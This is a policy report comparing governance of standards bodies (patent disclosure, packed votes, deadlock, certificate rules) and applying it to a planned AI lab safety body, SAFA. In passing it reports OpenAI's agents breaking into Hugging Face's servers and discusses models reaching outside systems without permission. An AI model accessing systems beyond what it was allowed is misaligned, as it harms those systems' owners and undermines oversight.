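*Technical Standards and Ex Ante Disclosure* (2013), a study by law professor Jorge Contreras commissioned by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, found that VITA's rule did not measurably reduce the number of standards it started or adopted, lower their quality, or increase the time members had to spend on them. Contreras also found no compelling evidence that the rule made standards take longer or pushed royalties down. These results answer critics' main practical objection, that the rule would slow VITA's work and drive patent owners away. They are weaker evidence that the rule prevents ambushes, because VITA is small and ambushes are rare enough that a few years without one could be luck.

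Since 2007, IEEE has let patent owners state a maximum royalty, but few have done so. An owner gains little by naming its price first if no other owner has to name one.

#### The W3C's free licence

The W3C went further in 2004, after public protests against a draft policy that would have allowed royalties on web standards. A company that joins a working group promises to license its essential patents free of charge, whether or not it discloses them. To exclude a particular patent, it must say so within 150 days of the first public draft, or within a shorter period for material added later. The W3C then convenes a group to decide how to respond, for example by designing around the patent.

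A W3C member that says nothing gives up its royalty, whereas a JEDEC member that said nothing kept its chance of one. The W3C member therefore has its own reason to search its files, and nobody has to prove what its representative knew. But the promise binds only companies that join the group, and a firm with valuable patents may prefer to stay outside. Web developers have accepted that risk in return for standards they can normally use for free.

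#### IEEE's stricter promise

IEEE still let patent owners charge royalties, but in 2015 it tried to define a reasonable one. It recommended basing the royalty on the smallest saleable product that uses the standard. The choice of product matters because a 1 per cent royalty is five cents on a $5 Wi-Fi chip but $5 on a $500 phone. The policy also barred patent owners who had promised to license on reasonable terms from seeking a court order against a manufacturer until the courts had largely settled the dispute over those terms.

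Several large patent owners, including Qualcomm, Ericsson and Nokia, refused to make promises on these terms. Work on Wi-Fi continued, but manufacturers had less assurance about some of the patents they would need. A revision that took effect in January 2023 made the smallest-product approach optional and relaxed the rule on court orders, leaving the milder limit that IEEE has now. IEEE could not make the owners sign the stricter promise. The labs planning SAFA would likewise be unable to make a company like Meta accept a disclosure rule it found too demanding.

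#### Blanket disclosures

A member can also comply with a disclosure rule and reveal almost nothing. In a blanket disclosure, a company states that it may own essential patents and will license them, but does not list any. IEEE accepts blanket disclosures, while ETSI generally expects its members to identify the patents. A blanket disclosure saves the company an expensive search. The committee gets a licensing promise, but can't tell which part of the draft is patented or what to design around.

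*Disclosure Rules and Declared Essential Patents* (Bekkers, Catalini, Martinelli, Righi and Simcoe, 2017) examines the disclosure archives of thirteen major standards bodies. It finds that small differences in the rules affected which patents companies disclosed, what licensing terms they promised, and how often the patents later ended up in court.

Asking for a detailed list can lead companies to disclose too much, because a company that might lose an undisclosed patent has good reason to list anything that could be relevant. David Goodman and Robert Myers had experts examine the patents that companies had declared essential to third-generation mobile phones, and reported in 2005 that only about a fifth of the patent families were essential. A committee that receives hundreds of irrelevant patents may overlook the few that matter.

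### What a frontier lab might hide

A lab on SAFA's drafting committee would probably care less about royalties than about which rules its models could meet. It might know of an incident that a proposed rule should cover, or have an unreleased model that would fail a proposed test. It might also own the method the test requires. The table compares these interests with the disclosure duties in current laws and plans.

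| What a lab might hide | Duties that reach it | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| An incident | The EU code's reporting deadlines, SAFA's planned rules, the White House task force's request for reports | Near misses, and incidents that the lab does not classify as serious |
| An unreleased capability | Amodei's embedded evaluators, the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement | Labs without evaluators, and anything that members choose not to share |
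| A bad test result | The EU code's reports on new models, the accord's outside auditors | Informal tests, and results from models that a lab never releases |
| Ownership of a required testing method | None in the published accounts of SAFA or the accord | Nearly everything |

In 2025 California adopted another duty with SB 53, which requires large developers to send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. It is one of the few duties that apply before a model's release.

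Most of these duties were not designed to expose conflicts of interest in a committee. A lab that reports an incident to the European Commission has met its legal duty, but the people voting on SAFA's incident rule may never hear about the incident. Just as JEDEC's members wanted to know about patents before they chose a design, SAFA's members would need to know about a relevant failure before they voted on a test.

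The fourth interest is the most like a patent, and the existing remedies would apply with little change. SAFA could follow the W3C and require members to license any mandatory testing method for free to every company that has to use it. It could also follow VITA and require owners to state their price before a vote. Under either rule, the lab that designed a test would still have an advantage, because its staff would already know what the test measures and could train a model to pass it. The committee could at least ask who wrote a proposed test and which models had already been run on it.

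Remedies for the other three are harder to copy. Rambus and Qualcomm had to reveal their patents to make money from them, but a lab that hides a failed test benefits only as long as nobody finds out. Patent offices also publish most applications within eighteen months, while no public register lists the failures of unreleased models. The chance of being caught could therefore be far below 95 per cent. A court would also have no royalty to cancel, so SAFA would need another penalty, such as reopening the rule or suspending the lab's vote.

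A policy that states "what, when, how, and to whom" members must disclose, as the Federal Circuit demanded, would still be useful. For example, a rule could require a lab to tell a named SAFA officer within five days whenever it discovers that a model reached an outside system without permission. That would be much harder to evade than a duty to share "relevant safety information". The rule should also require the lab to ask its security and research teams before it answers, because its representative may know as little as Dell's engineer did.

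Trade secrecy would block some of this disclosure. Like the patent claims Rambus had not yet filed, an unreleased capability is valuable, unfinished and likely to reveal a lot about a company's plans. Neither appeals court interpreted JEDEC's vague policy as requiring members to reveal their plans. JEDEC's lawyer testified that members were not supposed to discuss their future plans, because antitrust law discourages competitors from doing so. A lab could raise the same objection if SAFA asked it to describe its next model to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

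An independent officer could solve part of the problem. Suppose SAFA is about to vote on a test for autonomous hacking, and one lab knows that its next model fails. The lab could tell the officer in confidence, and the officer could require it to abstain without giving the reason. With only three founding members, though, the other two would probably guess why. The officer might do better to collect results from every member and tell the committee only how many models had failed.

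Somebody would also have to check that the labs told the officer the truth. Qualcomm kept denying its role throughout the trial and afterward, and Rambus's witnesses gave misleading testimony until a judge forced the company to hand over documents it had withheld. Courts can order a company to produce its emails, but a private standards body can do so only if its members agree to this when they join. Embedded evaluators might see some of the same material earlier. Otherwise, SAFA would depend largely on employees willing to report their own company.

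## Can voting rules prevent capture, deadlock and walkouts?

A member that has disclosed all its interests can still vote for them, so standards bodies also need rules about who votes, how large a majority a proposal needs and who hears complaints. Without good rules, a firm or bloc may capture the body for its own commercial benefit, rival blocs may each have enough votes to block the other, or a firm that expects to lose may take its proposal to a different body. A rule that prevents one of these failures can make another more likely.

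### Hydrolevel and the unofficial letter

A low-water fuel cutoff shuts off a boiler's fuel when the water gets too low, because a boiler that runs dry can explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the American market for these devices for decades when Hydrolevel began to sell one with a time delay. In early 1971 Hydrolevel won over Brooklyn Union Gas, a long-standing McDonnell & Miller customer.

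Both firms needed their products to satisfy the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), which 46 states had adopted. John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982), he and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, drafted a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get a negative answer. Another McDonnell & Miller executive sent it. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who wrote the reply. Because he treated the reply as "unofficial", he did not have to show it to the rest of the subcommittee, and an ASME employee signed it without checking it.

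The reply said that a time delay gave "no positive assurance" that the water would stay at a safe level. That did not follow, because a manufacturer could mount the device high enough to allow for the delay. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen nevertheless told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

By the time Hydrolevel complained in 1972, James had become the subcommittee's chairman. ASME conceded that its code did not forbid time delays, but it also "confirmed the intent" of the first letter and ended its reply with a warning that James had suggested. After a newspaper article in 1974, ASME investigated again, did not discover that James had helped to write the original question, and cleared all its officials. His role became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel sued, but before the trial it had sold everything, except the lawsuit, for salvage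 value.

A jury found ASME liable, and the Supreme Court upheld the result by six votes to three. The majority held that ASME was liable for what its officials did in its name, even if they acted only to benefit their employers, because ASME was in the best position to prevent such abuse. The dissenters pointed out that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and that one fraudulent answer had exposed it to potentially crippling damages. ASME eventually settled for $4.75 million.

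A stricter voting rule would not have helped Hydrolevel, because nobody voted on the letter. ASME could have barred officials from answering questions that affected their employers' competitors, or published each answer with the names of the people who wrote it. A full committee could not review 20,000 answers a year, but publishing them would have taken little work and might have exposed Hardin within weeks. If SAFA writes a testing rule, somebody will have to decide whether a given test satisfies it, and the people who understand the test best may work for one of the labs.

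### How steel makers packed a meeting

In 1980, nearly all conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through a building, was steel. A manufacturer of plastic conduit asked the National Fire Protection Association to approve its product in the National Electrical Code, and one of the association's professional panels agreed. The proposal then went to the annual meeting, where a simple majority of the members present could reject it.

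According to the U.S. Supreme Court's 1988 ruling, Allied Tube & Conduit, the largest American producer of steel conduit, and its allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic conduit. Allied alone recruited 155 of them, including employees from divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. The steel companies spent more than $100,000 on fees and expenses. Group leaders told the recruits where to sit and used walkie-talkies and hand signals to direct their votes. Plastic conduit lost by 394 votes to 390.

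The manufacturer appealed to the association's board, which refused to intervene because the steel companies had got around the rules without breaking them. At the U.S. Supreme Court hearing, Allied's lawyer stressed that the association let interested members choose representatives and tell them how to vote. Allied had already admitted that it conspired to keep plastic out of the code. The jury found that Allied had broken none of the association's rules and had acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic was unsafe, but also that it had subverted the process and unreasonably harmed competition. The jury awarded $3.8 million in damages, which antitrust law triples.

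The Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that Allied did not have the immunity that companies have when they lobby a legislature. The majority wrote that an association cannot excuse its members' conduct "simply by adopting rules that fail to provide such safeguards". Justice Byron White dissented, arguing that the people who make and sell a product usually understand it best, and that fear of lawsuits would keep them from speaking frankly about its dangers.

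The safety concern was real, since scientists had reason to think that plastic conduit might give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire. The association's 1984 code allowed it in buildings of fewer than three storeys, a compromise that members might have reached one edition earlier in an honest debate. Hovenkamp notes that use of plastic conduit grew rapidly after the association reversed itself under the threat of antitrust action.

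An obvious remedy is to require more than a simple majority. If all 230 recruits voted no, the other members favoured plastic by 390 to 164. The table shows how many recruits the steel companies would have needed to defeat the proposal under different rules, assuming a tie defeats it.

| Majority required | Recruits needed to block plastic conduit |
|---|---|
| More than half | 226 |
| Two-thirds | 32 |
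| Three-quarters | 0 |

A high threshold makes it harder to pack a meeting and pass a bad rule, but it also makes a good rule easier to block. Counting votes by company would have helped the plastic manufacturer more, because Allied's own employees would have shared one vote. But some of the recruits worked for independent sales agents, so the association would have had to decide whether an agent who depended on Allied's commissions counted as a separate company.

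### What SawStop alleged and what the courts decided

The steel companies had to buy their votes. A safety proposal may be even harder to pass if the companies it would bind already have seats on the committee.

Stephen Gass invented a safety device for table saws that stops and retracts the blade when it touches a person. When the device works properly, the user suffers a small nick instead of a serious injury. His company, SawStop, tried to license it to the major manufacturers, but the talks collapsed. In December 2002 he asked Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety standards are widely accepted, to require this kind of technology on every table saw. UL's table-saw panel did not adopt the proposal.

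SawStop sued the manufacturers in 2014. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described the case in its rulings in *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Inc* (2015) and *SD3 II LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Incorporated* (2018).

| SawStop's allegation | What the courts decided |
|---|---|
| In October 2001 the manufacturers agreed that none of them would license the technology | Plausible enough to proceed in 2015, but dismissed as filed too late; the 2018 appeal failed and no court tried the claim |
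| The manufacturers controlled UL's panel and voted as a bloc against the proposal | Dismissed, because the alleged facts implied nothing beyond ordinary participation |
| The manufacturers then obtained blade-guard standards that imposed needless costs on SawStop | Dismissed for the same reason |

So no court found that the manufacturers had captured UL. SawStop also had a large commercial interest in the outcome, because it had asked for royalties of about 8 per cent of a saw's wholesale price. A panel member could have opposed a compulsory rule for honest reasons. The device was expensive and new to the market, it didn't prevent some other common injuries, and one industry insider worried that users would stop using other protections.

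SawStop's account of the manufacturers' motive is still relevant to AI. In that account, if one large manufacturer adopted the device, injured customers could argue in court that everyone else's saws were defective. A company worried about such lawsuits would want no standard at all, unlike a company fighting over a radio design, which usually wants a standard based on its own. A frontier lab might fear that an official list of safeguards would help the people suing it.

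The Fourth Circuit stressed that SawStop had not accused anyone of thwarting UL's normal procedures. If those procedures give manufacturers too much weight, a proposer who loses a vote is unlikely to win in court, so the standards body has to correct the imbalance itself. Many standards bodies sort their members into interest classes, such as producers, users and independent experts. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits American standards bodies, has long used a test under which no class has more than a third of the seats on a safety standards committee.

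This depends on putting people in the right class. SawStop alleged that some of the UL panel's supposedly independent consultants were aligned with the manufacturers. *Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, an open letter on corporate conduct standards signed by more than forty campaign groups, asks for precise definitions of each class, public registers of members' interests, and no industry role in choosing who represents everyone else. Applying these rules takes longer than inviting whoever is interested, and somebody has to pay for independent members' time.

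### Why the ultra-wideband group gave up

In December 2002, IEEE authorised work on a standard for ultra-wideband, a short-range radio technology intended to carry several streams of high-definition video around a home. The WiMedia alliance, led by Intel, and the UWB Forum, promoted by the chipmaker Freescale, backed incompatible designs. RCR Wireless News' *Plans for UWB standard end in acrimony* (2006) describes three years of animosity in which neither design won the required 75 per cent of the vote.

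In January 2006 the 802.15.3a group voted to disband, with 94.7 per cent in favour. Microwave Journal's *UWB Standardization Collapses* called this probably the group's only consensus in at least two years. Robert Heile, who chaired the parent working group, explained in *withdrawal of the 802.15.3a PAR* (2006) that one alliance would have accepted a joint proposal, but the other would not and had enough votes to block progress. He wrote that the alliances agreed to "duke it out in the market place". Neither design became common in consumer electronics.

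The 75 per cent rule alone does not explain the deadlock. *UWB Derails But Wi-Fi Stays On Track* (Network Computing, 2006) reports that rival groups working on a faster version of Wi-Fi agreed unanimously on a compromise draft at the same meeting in Hawaii. Another group in Heile's committee settled a similar problem by putting two optional radio designs in one standard, and IEEE recorded votes of 158 to 19 and later 96 to 2 in favour. That compromise is tolerable for radios, but a safety standard with two optional tests would let each lab choose the one its model passes.

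Heile did think the threshold contributed. In *Proposed action on 802.15.3a PAR withdrawal*, an email to IEEE colleagues, he said that it made blocking "relatively easy" and that such collisions were becoming more common. He also suspected that companies were putting economic pressure on voters, though this was difficult to prove. In a reply under the same title, Sherman (2006) listed some remedies that people had suggested: lower the threshold to 66 per cent, give each company one vote, or automatically split a project when it reached a defined stalemate. He preferred that committees document sound specifications and let the market choose.

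### When a neutral party should step in

Timothy Simcoe's *Standard Setting Committees* (2012) supports the view that commercial stakes cause much of the delay. He studied the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical rules by "rough consensus" instead of formal votes. Its standard-setting slowed between 1993 and 2003, as the internet became a business. Simcoe compared proposed standards with informational documents that went through the same organisation, which companies had less reason to fight over, and linked the slowdown to conflict over who would gain from the standards.

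A simple war of attrition shows how the stakes lengthen a fight. Suppose a firm gets *W* if its design wins and *L* if its rival's does, and discounts future income at a rate *r* per year. Let *h* be the yearly rate at which the rival gives in. By waiting, a firm gains *h*(*W* − *L*) a year from the chance of winning but loses *rL* a year from the delay. Each is willing either to wait or to concede when these are equal:

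*h* = *rL*/(*W* − *L*)

Either firm may concede at this rate, so the expected length of the fight is 1/(2*h*), or (*W* − *L*)/(2*rL*). With *L* at 3 and a discount rate *r* of 10 per cent, the formula gives these results.

| Value of winning (*W*) | Expected delay | Value to each firm of fighting | Value to each firm of an immediate coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.7 years | 3 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 5 years | 3 | 4.5 |
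| 9 | 10 years | 3 | 6 |

On average, the fight uses up all the extra value that a firm gains by winning. Both firms would do better if a neutral party picked the winner by coin toss on the first day.

A coin toss, however, ignores which design is better. Farrell and Simcoe's *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (2012) models a committee whose members know more than outsiders about the quality of their own proposals. A firm with a strong proposal will hold out longer, so the better design tends to win, but only after a delay. A neutral party with no technical knowledge can sometimes improve the outcome by ending the dispute, particularly when the firms' private stakes are high.

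If one design would be worth $100 million a year to users over ten years and the other $110 million, tossing a coin immediately yields $1,050 million on average. Even if the committee would always choose the better design after arguing, the argument yields more than the coin toss only if it ends within about five and a half months. If the better design were worth $150 million a year, that limit would be twenty months.

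The difference in quality between two safety tests could be much larger than that, because a bad test might miss the capability it was meant to find. SAFA would therefore need a neutral party who could judge the tests, not just settle the dispute. It would also need a suitable default for when members can't agree. Both ultra-wideband alliances lost something when their talks failed, but a lab that opposed a safety rule would get what it wanted if talks failed. SAFA could reduce this advantage by having an independent panel set a temporary rule if the members miss a deadline.

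### How IEEE reorganised a disputed group

IEEE tried outside intervention a few months after the ultra-wideband group disbanded. Its 802.20 group was writing a mobile broadband standard that Qualcomm supported, while Intel and Motorola backed a competing technology, mobile WiMAX. Critics accused members of improperly voting as a bloc for Qualcomm, and the group's chairman, Jerry Upton, acknowledged that he was a Qualcomm consultant, according to Next TV's *802.20 Standards Work Group Halted at IEEE*.

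The critics were not neutral either. Motorola, which filed one of the appeals, said the appeal panel's findings supported many of its claims. Urgent Communications' *IEEE halts work on 802.20 standard* also reported that members of the WiMAX group had begun attending 802.20 meetings "in droves", after sending no more than one representative per company to most sessions in 2005. An open committee has difficulty telling whether participants want to improve a standard or stop it.

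In May 2006 IEEE warned its 802.20 group that members had not fully disclosed their affiliations and that one interest might dominate the group (Mills 2006, *Update on IEEE 802.20*). On 8 June the Standards Board suspended the group. The memo announcing the decision cites a lack of transparency and "possible" dominance, so the board acted before it had proved capture (Mills 2006, *Status of 802.20*). The board cancelled two meetings and asked for evidence. Anyone interested could submit up to 2,500 words of factual information by the end of August (IEEE 2006).

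Converge Digest's *IEEE-SA Adopts Plan to Move 802.20* reported that in September the board replaced all the group's officers and appointed new committees to run its ballots. Concerns about dominance continued under the new leaders. In July 2007 the parent committee's members without conflicts of interest gave each company one vote, however many employees or consultants it had in the room. The group then voted to send its draft to ballot, with no votes against, according to Microwave Journal's *IEEE Modifies Balloting Procedures in IEEE 802.20*.

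The change of leaders had already improved cooperation, so the new voting rule deserves only part of the credit. But IEEE restored a working process in a group whose members it could not count on to police themselves. It had the power to replace the officers and change the votes, and some of the people using that power had no stake in the outcome. By the time IEEE approved the standard in 2008, mobile networks were moving to other technologies.

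### Forum shopping and the Open Secure AI Alliance

Nobody can force a firm to stay in a voluntary body. According to eWeek, the first hints that the ultra-wideband group would fail came in August 2005, when the WiMedia side turned to Ecma, a European body founded by computer makers. This is forum shopping, in which a firm looks for the standards body most likely to approve its proposal.

In *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006), the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole argue that sponsors want the standards body most favourable to them whose approval will still persuade users. Suppose customers will buy an AI model only if they think it is at least 70 per cent likely to be safe. A strict body approves only safe models, while a lenient one approves every safe model and half of the unsafe ones.

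| Customers' belief before any approval | Belief after the lenient body approves | What the lab needs |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89% | No approval |
| 60% | 75% | The lenient body |
| 40% | 57% | The strict body |

The most trusted labs can therefore avoid the strictest examination. The model also depends on customers to decide how strict an examination must be, and a customer may care whether an AI system writes reliable code but not whether a stranger could use it to build a weapon. If so, even the lab in the bottom row might find a lenient body good enough.

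AI companies already have more than one place to write safety rules. The Open Secure AI Alliance launched on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. A week later, it proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) guidelines. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) gives the membership as of 4 August. The table compares the alliance with the reported plans for SAFA.

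| | Open Secure AI Alliance | SAFA |
|---|---|---|
| Members | More than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Cisco and Hugging Face | Planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Who is missing | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined | Meta and many open-model developers were not expected in the first round |
| Incidents | Confidential reports of security incidents, agent misbehaviour and near misses | Planned rules on reporting safety and security incidents |
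| How members draft | Published a proposal for public comment | Private talks, described mostly by unnamed sources |

The two groups do not have to compete, and a lab could join both. The alliance wants to collect reports and warn the organisations affected, while SAFA would also qualify auditors and support tests before release. But their interests differ. Hugging Face, whose servers OpenAI's agents broke into, helped to draft SAFE, whereas SAFA's incident rules would come from companies whose own models have caused such incidents. A victim has good reason to want near misses reported, while a lab that has to report them may prefer a narrower definition of what must be reported. If the two bodies adopt different definitions, a lab could follow the narrower one and still claim to meet an industry standard.

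The steel companies could not escape the electrical code by leaving. Twenty-five states had adopted it word for word and another nineteen with minor changes, and many insurers would not cover a building that departed from it. So the companies fought to control the code. SAFA's main problem at first will probably be labs leaving, because a lab that leaves may lose very little. If governments or insurers begin to require SAFA's approval, fewer labs will leave, but capturing SAFA will become more valuable.

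### Voting in a body founded by three labs

The usual consensus rules produce odd results in a very small body. The table shows how many votes would defeat a proposal if SAFA gave votes only to its founders, to the six signatories of the accord, or to a mixed group of twelve. The mixed group has four votes for labs, four for customers and insurers, and four for independent researchers and public-interest groups.

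| Voters | More than half required | Two-thirds required | Three-quarters required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 founders | 2 votes block | 2 votes block | 1 vote blocks |
| 6 signatories | 3 votes block | 3 votes block | 2 votes block |
| 12 mixed members | 6 votes block | 5 votes block | 4 votes block |

With three members, IEEE's 75 per cent rule would give every founder a veto. A majority rule would let any two founders impose a test on the third, which might then leave. In the mixed group, a two-thirds rule seems the best of these choices. The four labs could not pass a rule by themselves or block one that everybody else supported. They would also have less reason to stay, so insurers, customers or a government would need to make membership worth having. SAFA could instead require a separate majority from each class of member, as the forum of web browsers and certificate issuers does, but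 then the labs would regain their veto.

One vote per company would help only if SAFA also looked at ownership. Google has invested in Anthropic, so even the three founders are not fully independent of each other. A consultant who earns most of their income from one lab should count as part of that lab, and 802.20 is a good reason to ask consultants about their income before the first vote.

The body also needs someone to hear complaints quickly. The table times the main disputes from the conduct or vote that caused them, except for 802.20, which is timed from the turmoil that O'Reilly's *IEEE 802.20 Mobile-Fi* dates to mid-2005.

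| Dispute | Who settled it | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrolevel | Supreme Court | 11 years |
| Plastic conduit | Supreme Court, on Allied's immunity | 8 years |
| SawStop | Appeals court, without a trial on the merits | 16.5 years |
| 802.20 | IEEE | 2 years |

Even two years is a long time in AI. An appeal panel could work faster if SAFA published drafts, votes and members' affiliations as it went along, so that the panel would not have to reconstruct them. Its members should come from outside the labs, because all three founders may have a stake in the result. The former officials reportedly under consideration to lead SAFA could serve on the panel only if the labs could not dismiss them for an unwelcome decision. The panel should also be able to reopen a vote when members have obeyed every rule but defeated the rules' purpose. The fire association's board thought it could not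 reopen the vote for the plastic manufacturer, and a jury later made Allied pay for the result.

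## How web browsers enforce security rules on certificate issuers

Browser makers can shut a company that breaks the rules for web certificates out of the market in a few months, whereas Hydrolevel waited eleven years for the courts to settle its complaint against ASME. The companies that issue certificates compete with one another, and careful checks cost them money while mostly protecting people who are not their customers. The rules for certificates are therefore safety standards, and they are closer to what SAFA would write than the rules for radios and plugs are.

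### What a certificate does

A web certificate is a small file that shows a browser it has reached the real site and not an impostor. It works in four steps:

1. The owner of a site, say bank.example, asks an issuer for a certificate and proves control of the address, for instance by placing a code from the issuer on the site.
2. The issuer signs a certificate that ties the address to the site's public key, a long number that browsers use to set up an encrypted connection.
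3. When somebody visits, the site sends the certificate, and the browser checks that the signature traces back to a root, one of the master certificates on its list of trusted issuers.
4. If it does, the page opens. If it doesn't, the visitor sees a full-page warning.

A browser will generally accept any trusted issuer's certificate for any site. Even a bank that chooses its own issuer carefully is therefore at risk, because a different issuer might give a criminal a certificate for bank.example. If the criminal can also intercept the traffic, he can pose as the bank and read what its customers send. Boing Boing (2017) described such certificates as a potential threat to "virtually the entire Internet population".

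In 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer, and created more than 500 false certificates. Somebody used a false certificate for Google's sites to spy on users at about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar had discovered the break-in weeks earlier but kept quiet. The browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted issuers, and it went bankrupt that September.

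In November 2011 the CA/Browser Forum, a consortium of issuers and browser makers, adopted the Baseline Requirements, minimum rules for issuing ordinary web certificates. Members had begun drafting the rules before the DigiNotar break-in, so it was not the only reason for them, but the issuers voted soon after DigiNotar, one of their competitors, went out of business.

### Who votes and who enforces

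The CA/Browser Forum has two classes of voting member, issuers and "certificate consumers", most of which make browsers. Under its *Bylaws*, a new rule needs two-thirds of the votes cast by issuers and 50 per cent plus one of those cast by certificate consumers. Each company has one vote, which it must send to a public mailing list.

On paper, certificate issuers and browser makers can each block a ballot that the other supports. The SSL Store's *CAB Forum Voting* describes a ballot that issuers supported by 24 votes to none, but whose outcome still depended on a single disputed vote from Microsoft. A Microsoft employee had sent the vote from an address that the mailing list rejected.

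The bylaws also state that the forum has "no regulatory or industry powers over its members or others". Browser makers enforce the rules by each deciding which roots to trust. Chromium's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns that an issuer that breaks the policy of Google's Chrome browser may be removed from Chrome's list of trusted roots. Site owners want certificates that work for every visitor, so few would buy from an issuer that a major browser doesn't trust. An issuer that leaves the forum must still follow the Baseline Requirements, because the browser makers require this of every issuer they trust.

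### The fight over certificate lifetimes

A certificate is accurate when issued, but the domain may later change hands, leaving the former owner with a working certificate. The issuer can revoke it, or cancel it early, but browsers often don't receive that information in time. An expiry date is more reliable because the browser reads it from the certificate itself. The first Baseline Requirements allowed certificates to last five years, and browser makers have pushed for shorter lifetimes ever since.

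Short certificate lifetimes mean more work for issuers and their customers, while the benefit goes mostly to website visitors. The table gives the four main votes, with abstentions in brackets.

| Vote | Longest lifetime proposed | Issuers, for and against | Browser makers, for and against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | 398 days | 1–24 (3) | 2–2 | Failed |
| March 2017 | 825 days | At least two-thirds for | More than half for | Passed |
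| September 2019 | 398 days | 11–20 (2) | 7–0 | Failed |
| April 2025 | 47 days from 2029 | 25–0 (5) | 4–0 | Passed |

The tallies come from the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 185* (2017), *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) and *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), and the March 2017 result comes from *Ballot 193* (2017).

In the first vote, even some browser makers thought Google was asking for too much. Microsoft agreed that certificate lifetimes should fall but called the proposed period "too short to be workable", as The SSL Store's *CAB Forum Unlikely To Vote For 1 Year Certificate Ballot* reported. Symantec, then one of the largest issuers, explained its vote in *Ballot 185 (Revised)* (2017), saying that it wanted companies to have time to plan and budget for the change and that it could accept a limit of about 27 months. A compromise with almost exactly that limit passed weeks later.

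Google tried again in 2019 with a proposal that would have roughly halved how long a mistake could last. At the time, an issuer could reuse a check of a site's details for 825 days and, on the last day, issue a certificate valid for another 825, so a mistake could last four and a half years.

Entrust, a large issuer, voted against the proposal. Bailey (2019), in *Ballot SC22*, complained on the company's behalf that it addressed "hypothetical security issues" without a comprehensive analysis of its value. He also cited a poll by another issuer, DigiCert, in which 81 per cent of responding customers opposed the change and 70 per cent had no automatic way to replace certificates. The poll had 545 responses, according to the exchange in Sleevi (2019), in *Ballot SC22*. Nobody polled the website visitors whom the change would protect. But Entrust's first objection was fair, since the proposal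 cited research on domains that change hands without estimating how many attacks a shorter limit would prevent.

In February 2020, five months after the vote failed, Apple imposed the limit itself, telling the forum that its devices would reject any certificate issued from 1 September with a lifetime above 398 days. DigiCert's Coclin (2020), in *One Year Public Trust SSL Certificates*, wrote that Apple had acted "unilaterally". Issuers could still sell two-year certificates, but these would have failed on every new iPhone. Entrust's *Apple announces 398 day maximum certificate lifetime* (2020) warned that Apple might also stop trusting the root of an issuer that exceeded the limit, which would disable all the issuer's other certificates. *Upcoming limits on trusted certificates* (Santoni, 2020) shows that in May an issuer's representative was still asking Apple to say publicly whether a longer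 certificate would break its root policy.

By 2025 issuers no longer openly resisted shorter certificate lifetimes. Apple proposed a 47-day limit, with support from Google, Mozilla and the issuer Sectigo, and no issuer voted against it. Six issuers that had rejected a 398-day limit in 2019 (Certum, D-TRUST, GlobalSign, GoDaddy, Izenpe and SwissSign) accepted one about an eighth as long. TWCA, a Taiwanese issuer that abstained, feared that sites unable to automate certificate renewal might give up encryption, according to AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*.

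We cannot tell from the votes how many issuers had changed their minds and how many had decided opposition was pointless. Davidson (2025), in *TLS Certificate Lifetimes Will Officially Reduce to 47 Days*, says the proposal went through several versions that incorporated comments from issuers and customers. Issuers had also found ways to protect their income. DigiCert sells plans of up to six years and replaces the certificates as they expire, so a shorter lifetime need not make each sale smaller. But everyone who voted in 2025 also knew what Apple had done after the previous vote.

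*SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) sets out three cuts to the maximum lifetime of a certificate: to 200 days from 15 March 2026, 100 days from 15 March 2027 and 47 days from 15 March 2029. The first cut is in force, and the issuer SSL.com has sold 198-day certificates since 11 March 2026, according to its page *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020*. From 2029 an issuer may reuse a check of who controls a domain for only ten days, so a certificate could rely on an outdated check for at most 57 days instead of four and a half years. A site will then need about eight certificates a year.

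### How browser makers removed Symantec and Entrust

In January 2017 an independent researcher found 108 certificates that Symantec had issued improperly. By March the number of suspect certificates was at least 30,000. Google found that Symantec had let at least four other organisations issue certificates through its systems without supervising them properly, and had been slow to disclose their failures. Redmond Magazine (2017) reported that Symantec disputed the charge.

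Google could not stop trusting Symantec's certificates overnight without breaking a large part of the web, as Symantec had accounted for more than 30 per cent of valid certificates in January 2015. Google first proposed to gradually shorten the maximum age at which Chrome would accept Symantec certificates, but adopted a slower plan after four months of public argument. Under that plan, set out in *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), Symantec would move its issuing to an independently run system by December 2017, and Chrome would reject all certificates from the old system from around 23 October 2018. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert instead of rebuilding it.

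The Entrust case began with a much smaller mistake. According to Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues*, about 26,700 of the company's certificates lacked a required link to its policy document. Entrust argued that the omission did not affect security, kept issuing certificates without the link and proposed changing the rule. The rules gave it five days to revoke the faulty certificates, but by 1 May 2024 it had revoked only 55 per cent.

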